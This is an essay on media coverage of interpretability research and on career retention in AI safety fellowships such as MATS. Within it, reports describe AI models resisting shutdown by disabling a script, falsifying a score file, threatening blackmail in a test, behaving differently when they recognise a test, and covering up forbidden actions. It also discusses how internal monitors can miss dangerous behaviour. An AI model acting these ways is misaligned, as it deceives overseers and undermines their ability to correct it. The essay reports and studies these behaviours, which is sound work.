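Most people who hear about interpretability do so through a news story, which may also be their first introduction to AI safety. News coverage could therefore reach people whom workshops and training programmes miss, including future students and the officials who write rules for AI.

### An easy subject to explain

In 2022 a LessWrong commenter suggested adding to Neel Nanda's list of arguments for interpretability that it is a good way to explain alignment to people with no technical background. The commenter would connect the subject with the familiar systems companies use to keep people on social media, then point out that AI keeps getting bigger and stronger. Listeners easily understood why alignment mattered and what researchers could do about it, but they tended to treat more theoretical topics, such as how to contain an AI that only answers questions,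 as thought experiments. The commenter thought no other approach to alignment was "anywhere near as good" for this purpose.

Journalists have similar reasons to like interpretability. They can state the problem in one sentence: nobody fully understands how these systems work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn this. The progress is also easy to describe. Amodei points out that in the previous year researchers had learned to trace a network's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it.

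The research also comes with pictures and a ready-made slogan. *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, The Decoder's report on a 2026 Anthropic paper, uses several of the company's diagrams. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for non-specialists, defines the field as the science of "reading an AI's mind".

MIT Technology Review (2026) also included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies, published on 12 January. Readers can gather from this that the research is important, but not necessarily that it has anything to do with preventing a catastrophe.

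### Golden Gate Claude and the Dallas experiment

Anthropic's best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, came from its 2024 research with sparse autoencoders. Researchers used them to find over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

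People can understand the point of this experiment, and find it funny, without knowing any mathematics. But it gives little idea of how much of the model remained unexplained. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million features would cover at most 3 per cent of them.

The features were also less tidy than the bridge example suggests. *God Help Us* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". A closer look might show that such a feature responds to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. By 2024 and 2025, according to the guide, researchers were "confused and miserable", so they were losing confidence in the tool at about the time it gave the public its most memorable example of interpretability.

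The Dallas experiment, in which researchers changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, was reported in a similar way. In its 2025 account, Anthropic acknowledged that the method was slow and incomplete. When The Decoder looked back on this research in 2026, it reported that an "AI microscope" had shown Claude working through questions in individual steps, but did not mention the method's limitations. Most readers will see only a one-sentence summary like this, which has little room for the limits.

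### The July 2026 paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published on 6 July 2026, is the fullest example of how a research result reaches the press. The paper starts from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared "workspace" that the other systems can read.

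The researchers looked for something similar in Claude with a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and chooses its next word after the last one. The researchers measured how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the final layer, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 sample texts to get a grid of numbers, J. They could then convert the activity at that layer, h, into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

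word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the part of the model that normally turns final activity into scores for words. Norm rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those this activity makes the model more likely to use, now or later. Because J is an average over many texts, the lens finds concepts the model could put into words in many different situations and filters out effects peculiar to one text.

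For example, the researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through processing, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They called the collection of these patterns the J-space, which accounted for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When they removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

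The researchers also tried the lens on a safety test designed to tempt a model into blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. This version of Claude never resorted to blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything, which suggests that it had recognised the situation as staged. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with this recognition, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. So it may have behaved well in the original test partly because it recognised the test.

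### What the reports left out

Anthropic published a summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on the same day, and journalists drew on it heavily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden 'thinking' workspace* is a typical general news report and quotes the summary often. The table shows which points were kept in the summary and then in the news report.

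| Point | Paper | Anthropic's summary | The Indian Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results do not show that Claude has experiences | Takes no position on experience | Yes | Yes |
| The blackmail test | Yes | Yes | No |
| The lens misses concepts without a single-word name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some of the lens's output makes no sense to researchers | Yes | No | No |
| The lens could miss dangerous behaviour | Yes | No | No |

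The last row matters most for safety. The researchers were not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model. They found that well-practised tasks bypass the J-space, so a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass it too. Anthropic's summary calls the lens "an imperfect tool" but leaves out this argument, so a journalist who relied on the summary would not have seen it.

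The Indian Express reported that the research could make language models more interpretable and help Anthropic influence their behaviour, but gave no safety-related reason for the work. It also reported that Claude may not need the J-space for "most reasoning tasks", which is nearly the opposite of what the researchers found. But it did mention the free code and an online demonstration that works with models anyone can download, so a curious student could have read the article and run a first experiment in an afternoon.

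Specialist outlets covered safety better. The Decoder described the blackmail test and linked it to earlier research on misbehaving models. But it stated as fact that Claude's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, while Anthropic had said only that it may have. Clubic's French report, *Claude a développé en silence une structure que les neuroscientifiques connaissent bien*, called the J-lens a safety tool first and a philosophical metaphor second. It explained how the lens had exposed a model's hidden goal, and warned readers not to take the findings as proof of artificial consciousness.

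These reports don't support the 2022 comment very well. The commenter had explained interpretability in order to explain why alignment matters, but The Indian Express explained interpretability without getting to alignment. The comment may also be out of date. In 2022, the other ways to explain why alignment matters were mostly abstract. By 2026 a journalist could describe an AI assistant that threatens to expose an affair to avoid being shut down, without mentioning the model's internals. The most alarming part of The Decoder's report comes from that scenario, a test that other safety researchers had designed to study behaviour.

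### Seven headlines

Many people read only the headline. The table below covers seven pieces, found through a web search, about the July paper or one of its experiments. It leaves out Anthropic's own pages and personal blogs. Besides the reports already mentioned, it includes *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (Tahir, 2026), from a Pakistani newspaper; *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, from Tom's Guide; *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, from Mint, an Indian business newspaper; and *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), from the news pages of the technology company IBM.

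| Headline | Term from psychology or brain science | Names Anthropic or Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Tahir | "mind" | Both |
| The Indian Express | "thinking" | Both |
| The Decoder | "inner monologue" | Both |
| Clubic | "neuroscientists" (in French) | Claude |
| Tom's Guide | "brain space" | Both |
| Mint | "consciousness" | Neither |
| Bergmann | None | Anthropic |

Six of the seven headlines use a term from psychology or brain science, and six name the company or its product. None mentions safety, risk or the word "interpretability". The sample is only illustrative. Even if a quarter of all headlines on the subject mentioned safety, a random sample of seven would include none that did about 13 per cent of the time. These seven also concern a single paper, whose comparison with consciousness made headlines about minds likely.

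Anthropic itself used this language in its summary, describing a word as being "on its mind", referring to Claude's "thoughts", and saying that the findings changed the company's understanding of how Claude's mind works. Anthropic also wrote that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. According to Bergmann, both admirers and critics still often took the company to be claiming that its models are conscious.

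Mint's article opens with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to count to five while it "introspects deeply". In the paper, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" during the count. The researchers present this as an example of the model holding a subject in its J-space because someone asked it to. A reader could easily mistake it for a sign of consciousness, since Mint's headline is about a search for consciousness.

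This could affect who enters the field. Someone drawn to interpretability by curiosity about machine minds may be a talented researcher, and may later become worried about AI risk. But someone who read only these headlines would have little reason to connect the research with AI safety.

### Amodei's appeal for researchers

In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that AI companies might soon build systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that it would be unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, able to find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He thought interpretability would probably reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI would arrive first.

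He also hoped interpretability would help settle arguments about risk. Researchers had not caught a model having deceitful or power-hungry thoughts outside artificial experiments, so the case for worrying depended on theory, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Clear evidence from inside a model would make it easier to win support for addressing the danger. Publicity about such evidence could help the whole field even if it never recruited anyone.

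But much of the essay is a direct appeal for researchers. Amodei told them it was an ideal time to join the field, because recent results had opened up many directions. He thought the work suited universities, and he appealed to neuroscientists in particular, as Chris Olah had six years earlier.

The same passage mentions job openings on Anthropic's interpretability team. Amodei also hoped to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers want explanations for decisions. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the research, and said competitors who did not want Anthropic to gain this advantage should invest more themselves.

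If the appeal worked, both the field and Anthropic would benefit. A student who read it and joined a university group would add to the field, and so would a rival company that expanded its safety team. A researcher who left a university group for Anthropic might do better work there, but the field would be no larger. Publicity about Claude may also bring Anthropic customers as well as staff.

The July paper helped other researchers more directly than a job advertisement would. Anthropic released the code, and Nanda, who works for a competitor, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose internals are public. Beginners can do the same without access to Claude. But the headlines mostly credited Anthropic, so a reader would learn more about the company than about the universities and training programmes where most newcomers start.

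The essay may also have given recruits the wrong idea of the job. Amodei's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but had spent the past year shifting towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Someone who joined to build an MRI for AI might now spend the week investigating why a model misbehaved. That work may well be more useful, but someone attracted by the beauty of the original project might enjoy it less.

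### Safety-washing

Some people suspect that companies publicise safety research mainly to improve their image. Segerie wrote in 2023 that part of safety research exists to make large companies' development of more powerful models look legitimate, though he did not think the problem was unique to interpretability. Using safety research to make a company or its products look safer than the research warrants is known as safety-washing.

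*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, an essay about the July paper, argues that hints of AI consciousness help a company attract talented staff and encourage customers to form emotional attachments to its product. It also complains that papers like the July one, with their beautiful figures and large social media campaigns, have become hard to tell apart from press releases, and predicts that the July paper will never be peer reviewed.

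Anthropic asked outsiders to comment on the research. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from Nanda, specialists in AI consciousness, and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory behind the research. This gave readers some independent views, but Anthropic chose the commentators, whereas authors do not choose a journal's reviewers.

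The main reply to the charge of safety-washing is that Anthropic has published results that make its own models look worse. A company that wanted only to reassure customers could have withheld them. The July paper cast doubt on Claude's good behaviour in the blackmail test. The researchers also used the lens on a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model falsified a score file instead of improving the system it was working on. While the model typed the false numbers, the lens showed the word "manipulation".

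The essay on the July paper anticipates this sort of reply. When AI companies first warned that their technology might destroy humanity, many people thought the warnings must be sincere because they were bad for business. According to the essay, the warnings turned out to be an excellent way to raise money, although some of the people who gave them were sincere. Publishing unflattering results could likewise improve a company's reputation for honesty, so it is weak evidence of good motives.

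Safety-washing can happen whatever a company's motives, so it is more useful to ask whether its claims go beyond its evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic's claims did so only slightly, if at all. In its summary, Anthropic was optimistic that the lens would catch problems other methods miss and admitted that the lens was imperfect, but left out the paper's argument that it could miss dangerous behaviour. The summary was somewhat rosier than the paper, but Anthropic did not claim there that the lens makes Claude safe.

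Release decisions would be a better test. Suppose a company publicises its interpretability research before ten releases, and the findings lead it to delay or change one of the models. The research would have been of some value, but only for one release in ten. Outsiders rarely have the information to make this comparison. Amodei suggested a law that would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it was too early to require the tests themselves.

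### The public face of AI safety after July 2026

From July 2026, just after the J-space paper came out, news stories about AI safety increasingly covered attacks on real computer systems by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and calls to slow down AI development. Journalists could explain these stories without describing what happens inside a neural network. The attacks also provided some of the evidence Amodei had hoped to get from interpretability, because they let the public see models doing harm outside artificial experiments.

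This probably makes interpretability less central to the field's public image than it was in early 2026, although nobody seems to have counted the news stories. Interpretability was also never most of what the companies published. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts from seven teams, including 35 (15 per cent) from the interpretability team, 50 from the alignment team and 39 from the group that tests models for dangerous abilities.

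The incidents have also given interpretability a new public role. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AIs on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team has therefore worked hard to find the causes of such incidents and explain them to the public.

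A student who reads one of these investigations would learn about a danger and the research in the same story, unlike one who saw only the July headlines. This might attract people who care more about preventing the next incident than about how neural networks work. They would probably move on more easily to evaluations or AI control, but they might also skip interpretability and go straight into those subjects.

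## Whether the recruits stay in AI safety

Someone who leaves AI safety after a year adds little to the field, however good her first project was. Training programmes and one outside researcher have published several retention figures, mostly between 75 and 83 per cent. None of the figures covers interpretability separately, and the surveys behind them missed about half of the people they were meant to cover.

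### MATS's 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It asked about their current work, job applications, publications and plans. Seventy-two alumni (46 per cent) answered.

Of the 72 people, 35 (49 per cent) said they were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and 21 (29 per cent) said they were doing alignment research independently. In total, 56 (78 per cent) placed themselves in AI safety.

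"Independently" covers very different situations. One person had about ten research ideas and planned to start with the quickest. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that staying was worthwhile. Both might call themselves independent researchers, but the second could easily have left the field a year later. If only people with a job or internship count, the share falls to 49 per cent.

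The 78 per cent may also leave out some people who were still in the field. One alumnus planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which can be AI safety work but fits neither category. Another had a university research post on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time, which is hard to count as staying in the field.

The survey also combined people who had finished MATS two years earlier with people who had finished less than a year earlier. The recent group was probably larger because the first programme was tiny. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that he was one of about five people who did research in it. A retention figure means little without a time period. If a tenth of the remaining people left AI safety each year, 90 per cent would still be in the field after one year, 73 per cent after three and 59 per cent after five.

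### The people who did not answer

If 72 people were 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total, and about 85 of them did not answer. The true share in AI safety depends on what those 85 were doing:

overall share = (response rate × share among respondents) + (non-response rate × share among non-respondents)

The overall share working on AI safety was between 36 per cent (56 out of 157, if none of the 85 did) and 90 per cent (141 out of 157, if all of them did). The same calculation gives a range of 22 to 76 per cent for the share with a job or internship in alignment or control.

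Neither extreme is likely. Non-respondents were probably less likely to be in AI safety, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it and may be embarrassed to do so. But people also ignore surveys because they are busy with demanding safety jobs. As an illustration, if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in the field, the overall share was 57 per cent. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on what non-respondents are doing.

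MATS could narrow the range by looking up its alumni. When a reader asked how many had joined AI companies, MATS replied that alumni's employers were usually public and that it was researching where each person worked.

### Later figures from MATS

MATS's later figures may come from that research. When MATS invited applications for its winter 2026 programme, it reported that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. MATS did not explain in the invitation how it got this figure, so it is unclear how many people it traced or who decided what counted as safety work.

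For summer 2026, MATS repeated the figure on a mailing list for language researchers, again limiting it to people who had graduated before 2025. But in the version for the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS said that about 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in the field, with no cut-off date. The cut-off is important because many fellows stay on for an extension after the main programme, as 75 of 98 did in one 2025 cohort. They were still doing AI safety research, but with MATS's support, which is little evidence of whether they would find a job once it ended.

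More recently, MATS says that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. The decline from 80 per cent could mean that people from the 2025 cohorts were still looking for work, that older alumni had left the field, or that MATS had changed how it counted. The earlier rise from 78 per cent in 2024 to 80 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the 2024 figure covered alignment and control, while the later one also included security.

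MATS also says that about 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. If so, some recruits make it easier for others to stay, because new organisations need staff. Kidd mentions two of the start-ups on MATS's list, Timaeus and Simplex, when he names its interpretability mentors. So at least a few people have gone from MATS to founding organisations that work on interpretability, though the list doesn't show how many others left.

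### Evidence from LinkedIn

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by using 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which works on AI governance. Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni were still in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

Clay warned readers to treat this figure as a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the information and then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. Two people who work in the field told him they were surprised the figure was so high.

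Clay's method also misses anyone who does not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who now designs payment software may be more likely to leave it out than someone applying for safety jobs. The 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. If 80 per cent of those 218 had stayed and nothing were known about the rest, the overall share could be anywhere from 39 to 90 per cent. Clay had about three times as many MATS alumni as the 2024 survey, but this range is almost as wide as the survey's because about half of the fellows are still missing.

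Some of the people he counted may also have been moving between temporary positions. Seventy-two of the 647, or 11 per cent, did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7 per cent for MATS and 20 per cent for ERA, another research fellowship. A second fellowship can be sensible, since changing careers often takes more than three months, but it also lets people stay in the field without having found a job in it.

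ARENA was not one of the nine fellowships Clay covered, but he found seven people who had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. The real number is probably higher, because people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. ARENA treats faster entry into AI safety careers as one of its four criteria for success. In spring 2025, it spent part of the final week helping participants plan their next steps, with careers talks and individual conversations with alumni working in the field. A survey at the end of a five-week course can record plans and job offers, but it is too early to measure whether people stay in the field.

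### Five months after an extension

The most detailed follow-up covers scholars from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, in which about half of the final presentations were on interpretability. Of these scholars, 36 went on to a four-month extension that ended in July 2024, and MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after it ended.

Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. The other three had not found employment. This means 83 per cent were still in the field at least part-time, but only 61 per cent full-time. By the earlier calculation, the full-time share of all 36 scholars could be anywhere from 31 to 81 per cent.

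Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were studying for a doctorate, one had co-founded an organisation and one was building skills in industry. MATS gives inconsistent figures for how many had joined established organisations. Its summary gives 6 per cent, or one person, for technical safety organisations, while the main text gives about 17 per cent, or three people, for established organisations. The higher figure fits better because, with the three people without work, it brings the total to 18.

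MATS had selected these scholars twice, for the main programme and then for the extension, and most hoped to join a leading AI company. Yet MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. The scholars worried about jobs that required three to five years of engineering experience, and those from outside the United States often had trouble with visas.

Some people who want to stay leave because they can't find a job. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, yet the hiring managers he spoke to still struggled to find people who were good enough. Fast-growing teams want recruits who can soon manage others, and he had heard of one manager there with 18 direct reports. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that highly selective hiring was keeping promising candidates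 out of the field. Interpretability could bring in many more people without adding AI safety jobs, and retention would then fall.

### Jobs at AI companies

Someone who joins an AI company after an interpretability project might investigate why a model misbehaved, explain a model's decisions to business customers, or help train a more powerful model. The company's name alone is not enough to tell which.

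In MATS's 2024 survey, alumni classified their own work. MATS later explained that those on safety teams at AI companies generally chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control", and that some also chose the capabilities category. It reported no separate figure for product roles, such as jobs making a model more convenient for customers.

One of the 72 respondents, or 1.4 per cent, chose capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7 per cent, which wrongly included two people who had not completed one of the four programmes. Two others who did belong to the group also chose capabilities, but they answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS considered this misleading because other late replies would still be missing.

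MATS listed how the three people described their work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and better pretraining methods generally produce more capable models. The second worked on both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies intended to improve AI safety. Going by these descriptions, only the first job is straightforwardly capabilities work.

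In reply to a reader, Clay used a different category, fellows who worked for the companies building the most powerful models but outside an explicit safety team. He estimated that 4.5 per cent of fellows, or around 30 people, were in this group, which could include lawyers and product designers as well as people who train models.

| Source | People traced | Still in AI safety | Counted outside safety |
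|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's 2024 survey | 72 | 78% | 1 person in capabilities |
| MATS's extension follow-up | 18 | 83%, including part-time work | 1 person in a technical job at an AI company |
| Clay | 647 | about 80% | about 30 people at leading AI companies, in any role outside a safety team |

There is no sign in these numbers that MATS and similar programmes send a large share of their people into capabilities work. But people who joined a pretraining team might be particularly reluctant to answer an AI safety programme's survey, so the 2024 figure could be too low. Clay's estimate does not have this problem, but he made it quickly and has offered to revisit it.

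Joining a safety team is also an ambiguous outcome, because the same piece of work could both make models safer and encourage companies to build stronger ones. Kidd thinks that "all safety work is capabilities work" to some extent. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people intended, but it also helped turn models into popular products, which gave companies a reason to build stronger ones. Kidd also argues that if one company shows that a safer model can compete, regulators can demand the same from its rivals.

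Survey designers could reduce the confusion by asking people what they do as well as where they work, including how much of their time they spend reducing serious risks from AI and who uses the results. Someone who spends four days a week making a model faster and one day testing it for deception would then count as one fifth of a safety worker, instead of a full one because she ticked the safety box.

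### Interpretability entrants

None of these sources breaks down its results by research topic. MATS came closest in its 2024 survey, reporting that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to continue in research. One wanted to learn how to break neural networks into parts, as groundwork for more theoretical alignment research. Another hoped to use interpretability to monitor a model's reasoning for deception. Both evidently still cared about safety, but MATS chose their answers as examples and did not say how many similar answers it received.

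The retention of interpretability entrants therefore remains unmeasured, as far as these sources show. A programme-wide figure can conceal a large difference, because

programme rate = (interpretability share × interpretability rate) + (other share × other rate)

The published total for MATS alumni is compatible with interpretability people staying in AI safety at either a higher or a lower rate than the others. Kidd put interpretability at about 26 per cent of the programme in January 2026. If that share also applied to earlier alumni, and 80 per cent of all alumni stayed, then a 90 per cent retention rate among people from other branches would imply a rate of only about 52 per cent among interpretability people. A 76 per cent rate among the others would imply about 91 per cent for interpretability.

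Interpretability appeals to people who enjoy taking neural networks apart, and they can keep doing that at a university or on a product team with no interest in AI risk. But they may also find it easier than others to stay in AI safety. Small models are cheap to study, conferences publish the results, and Kidd thinks much excellent interpretability research does not need the newest models. Someone without a job at a leading company can therefore keep doing research while looking for one.

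Self-reports make it harder to tell these possibilities apart. A university researcher who studies how models represent grammar might call her work alignment research because she first learned the methods at MATS, while someone who came to the same project through linguistics probably wouldn't. A survey would count only the first as retained in AI safety, even though both do the same research.

The published rates are almost certainly too high for entrants as a whole. An entrant's first AI safety work may be a weekend hackathon project, and most people who do one never reach a selective fellowship. Suppose 200 people try interpretability at hackathons. Ten later complete MATS and eight of them stay in AI safety, while another 12 of the 200 enter the field by other routes. Retention is then 80 per cent among those who completed MATS but 10 per cent among everyone who started. The recruitment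 argument depends on the rate for everyone who started, unless its advocates count only people who reach a fellowship as recruits.

Researchers could find out more by building on Clay's data, which he offers on request. One of the questions he suggests is how many people remain in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship. Researchers could add each person's first research topic to the data and have two people classify the current jobs separately. Hackathon organisers could keep a list of first-time participants and look them up after the same intervals.

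MATS may do some of this itself. In September 2026 it advertised for an analyst to build a system for tracking what fellows go on to do. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organisation's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what information to collect and when, and arrange for a random sample of informed evaluators to review it. If the system also records each fellow's stream, MATS could calculate retention for interpretability fellows.

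MATS would need several cohorts to learn much. If about 35 of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 work on interpretability, and everyone has about an 80 per cent chance of staying in AI safety, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around eight percentage points between the retention rates of the interpretability researchers and the rest. A real difference of ten points would therefore be hard to recognise in one cohort. With four cohorts of that size, the typical chance gap would fall to about four points, and MATS could probably detect a ten-point difference.

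## Moves from interpretability to other safety work

MATS's follow-ups count the alumni who stay in AI safety, but they don't show how many change research areas within it. Segerie's version of the recruitment argument depends on those changes, because he thinks most recruits would do more good outside interpretability. Several organisations and some well-known researchers have changed areas, but there is much less evidence about ordinary recruits.

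### Redwood, Conjecture and Apollo

*Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper behind the Mary-and-John exercise, came from the non-profit Redwood Research. The podcast Clearer Thinking once introduced Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, as Redwood's chief technology officer and the leader of its interpretability research. By August 2023, Segerie suspected that Redwood had stopped doing interpretability. He thought this was because whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

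This was Segerie's guess, not a statement from Redwood, but some of Redwood's results fit it. Its researchers had tried to explain how induction heads work in a tiny two-layer model. After four rounds of corrections, their explanation recovered 86 per cent of the model's performance on their measure, and they did not expect to find an explanation that people could fully understand.

Redwood's next agenda was AI control. Shlegeris later recalled that after he and his colleagues finished their first control paper, they seriously considered closing Redwood and going to work at AI companies. They kept it open, so he moved from interpretability to control without leaving Redwood. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, went to Google DeepMind and continued with interpretability.

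Shlegeris moved on from interpretability, but his career is a poor test of the recruitment argument because interpretability did not bring him into the field. Before Redwood, he had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, also turned partly away from interpretability in 2023. Its new agenda was "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. Lee Sharkey had worked on sparse autoencoders as a research engineer at Conjecture, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. He later co-founded Apollo Research and was its chief strategy officer.

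Apollo combined interpretability with tests of whether models deceive people. Its Alignment Forum page, *Apollo Research (org)*, lists 11 people as co-authors of Apollo's one-year update. Six of them also co-wrote a paper on finding the features that matter most to a network's computation, so interpretability was a large part of Apollo's work.

Sharkey has since left for Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability, so he went from one interpretability job to another. His is the only well-documented departure from Apollo's team. The September 2025 journal version of the review by Sharkey and colleagues lists six authors under Apollo, including him, but those affiliations date from when they wrote the paper and don't show where they went next.

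### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Neel Nanda gradually changed his mind about what mechanistic interpretability could achieve. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He had once thought the field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now thought it had a high chance of being a medium-sized one. He also considered it probably too popular relative to other alignment research, since it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

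His team announced its new approach, pragmatic interpretability, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It would now choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and check its progress on tasks with measurable results.

The team calls the long-term goal of a project its "North Star" and the measurable task a "proxy task". For example, the North Star might be to stop future models acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the proxy task is to take a current model that does this and try to make it stop. The team thinks researchers should try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

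One case that impressed the team came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found no misaligned behaviour at all. Unfortunately, the model had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's researchers dealt with this. They recorded the model's internal activity on one prompt saying that it was in a test and another saying that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted one from the other:

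v = activity on the test prompt − activity on the real-user prompt

The result, v, is called a steering vector. It roughly represents the model's recognition that it is in a test. The researchers then ran the alignment tests again while subtracting some multiple, k, of this vector:

new activity = old activity − k × v

The model now showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. The vector might also have contained something that caused the misbehaviour, which would make that figure misleading. The DeepMind team did not think this had happened, but advised researchers to check for it.

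Nanda called the method "incredibly stupid" but admired the result. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than a subtraction based on two prompts, although interpretability researchers had spent years on them, partly hoping to find cleaner versions of such concepts.

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first the team measured how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activity while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reproduction had to be before it was useful, and Nanda felt he learned little in the first half of the year.

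He learned more once the team tried to use sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that a detector built from sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were much better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has any information about a person or place.

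The team's own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no access to the model's internals. The model had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that it would soon shut down. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nanda thought this might be a sign of danger, although his manager expected it to be boring.

The researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the project. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instructions, so confusion may not explain every case.

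### Whether this counts as moving on

Google DeepMind says that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter. It defines "mechanistic" as using a model's internals and "interpretability" as explaining the model's behaviour. The team used to do only research that fit both definitions, but now does research that fits either.

| | Aims to explain behaviour | Has another aim |
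|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Finding the attention heads behind the Mary-and-John result | Steering Claude so that a test works again |
| Does not use internals | Reading Gemini's reasoning about the shutdown | Most ordinary machine learning |

If interpretability means research that explains how a network produces its outputs, the shutdown study still counts as interpretability, but Steering Claude does not, because the researchers used Claude's internals to repair an evaluation and understood only part of what was going on. So the team has partly moved to other work and partly widened the subject, depending on the project.

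The same is true of people who learn under Nanda at MATS. Two of his team's scholars, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, studied what to do when training data would teach a model something unwanted and nobody can clean the data. After several ideas failed, they found they could remove the internal patterns for the unwanted concepts during training. In one test this prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general.

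Their project began in an interpretability stream, but its purpose falls under alignment training. A count of scholars by stream would still include them under interpretability, although they were already doing roughly what Segerie hopes recruits will go on to do. This suggests that some people move to other safety work without leaving their mentor or team.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

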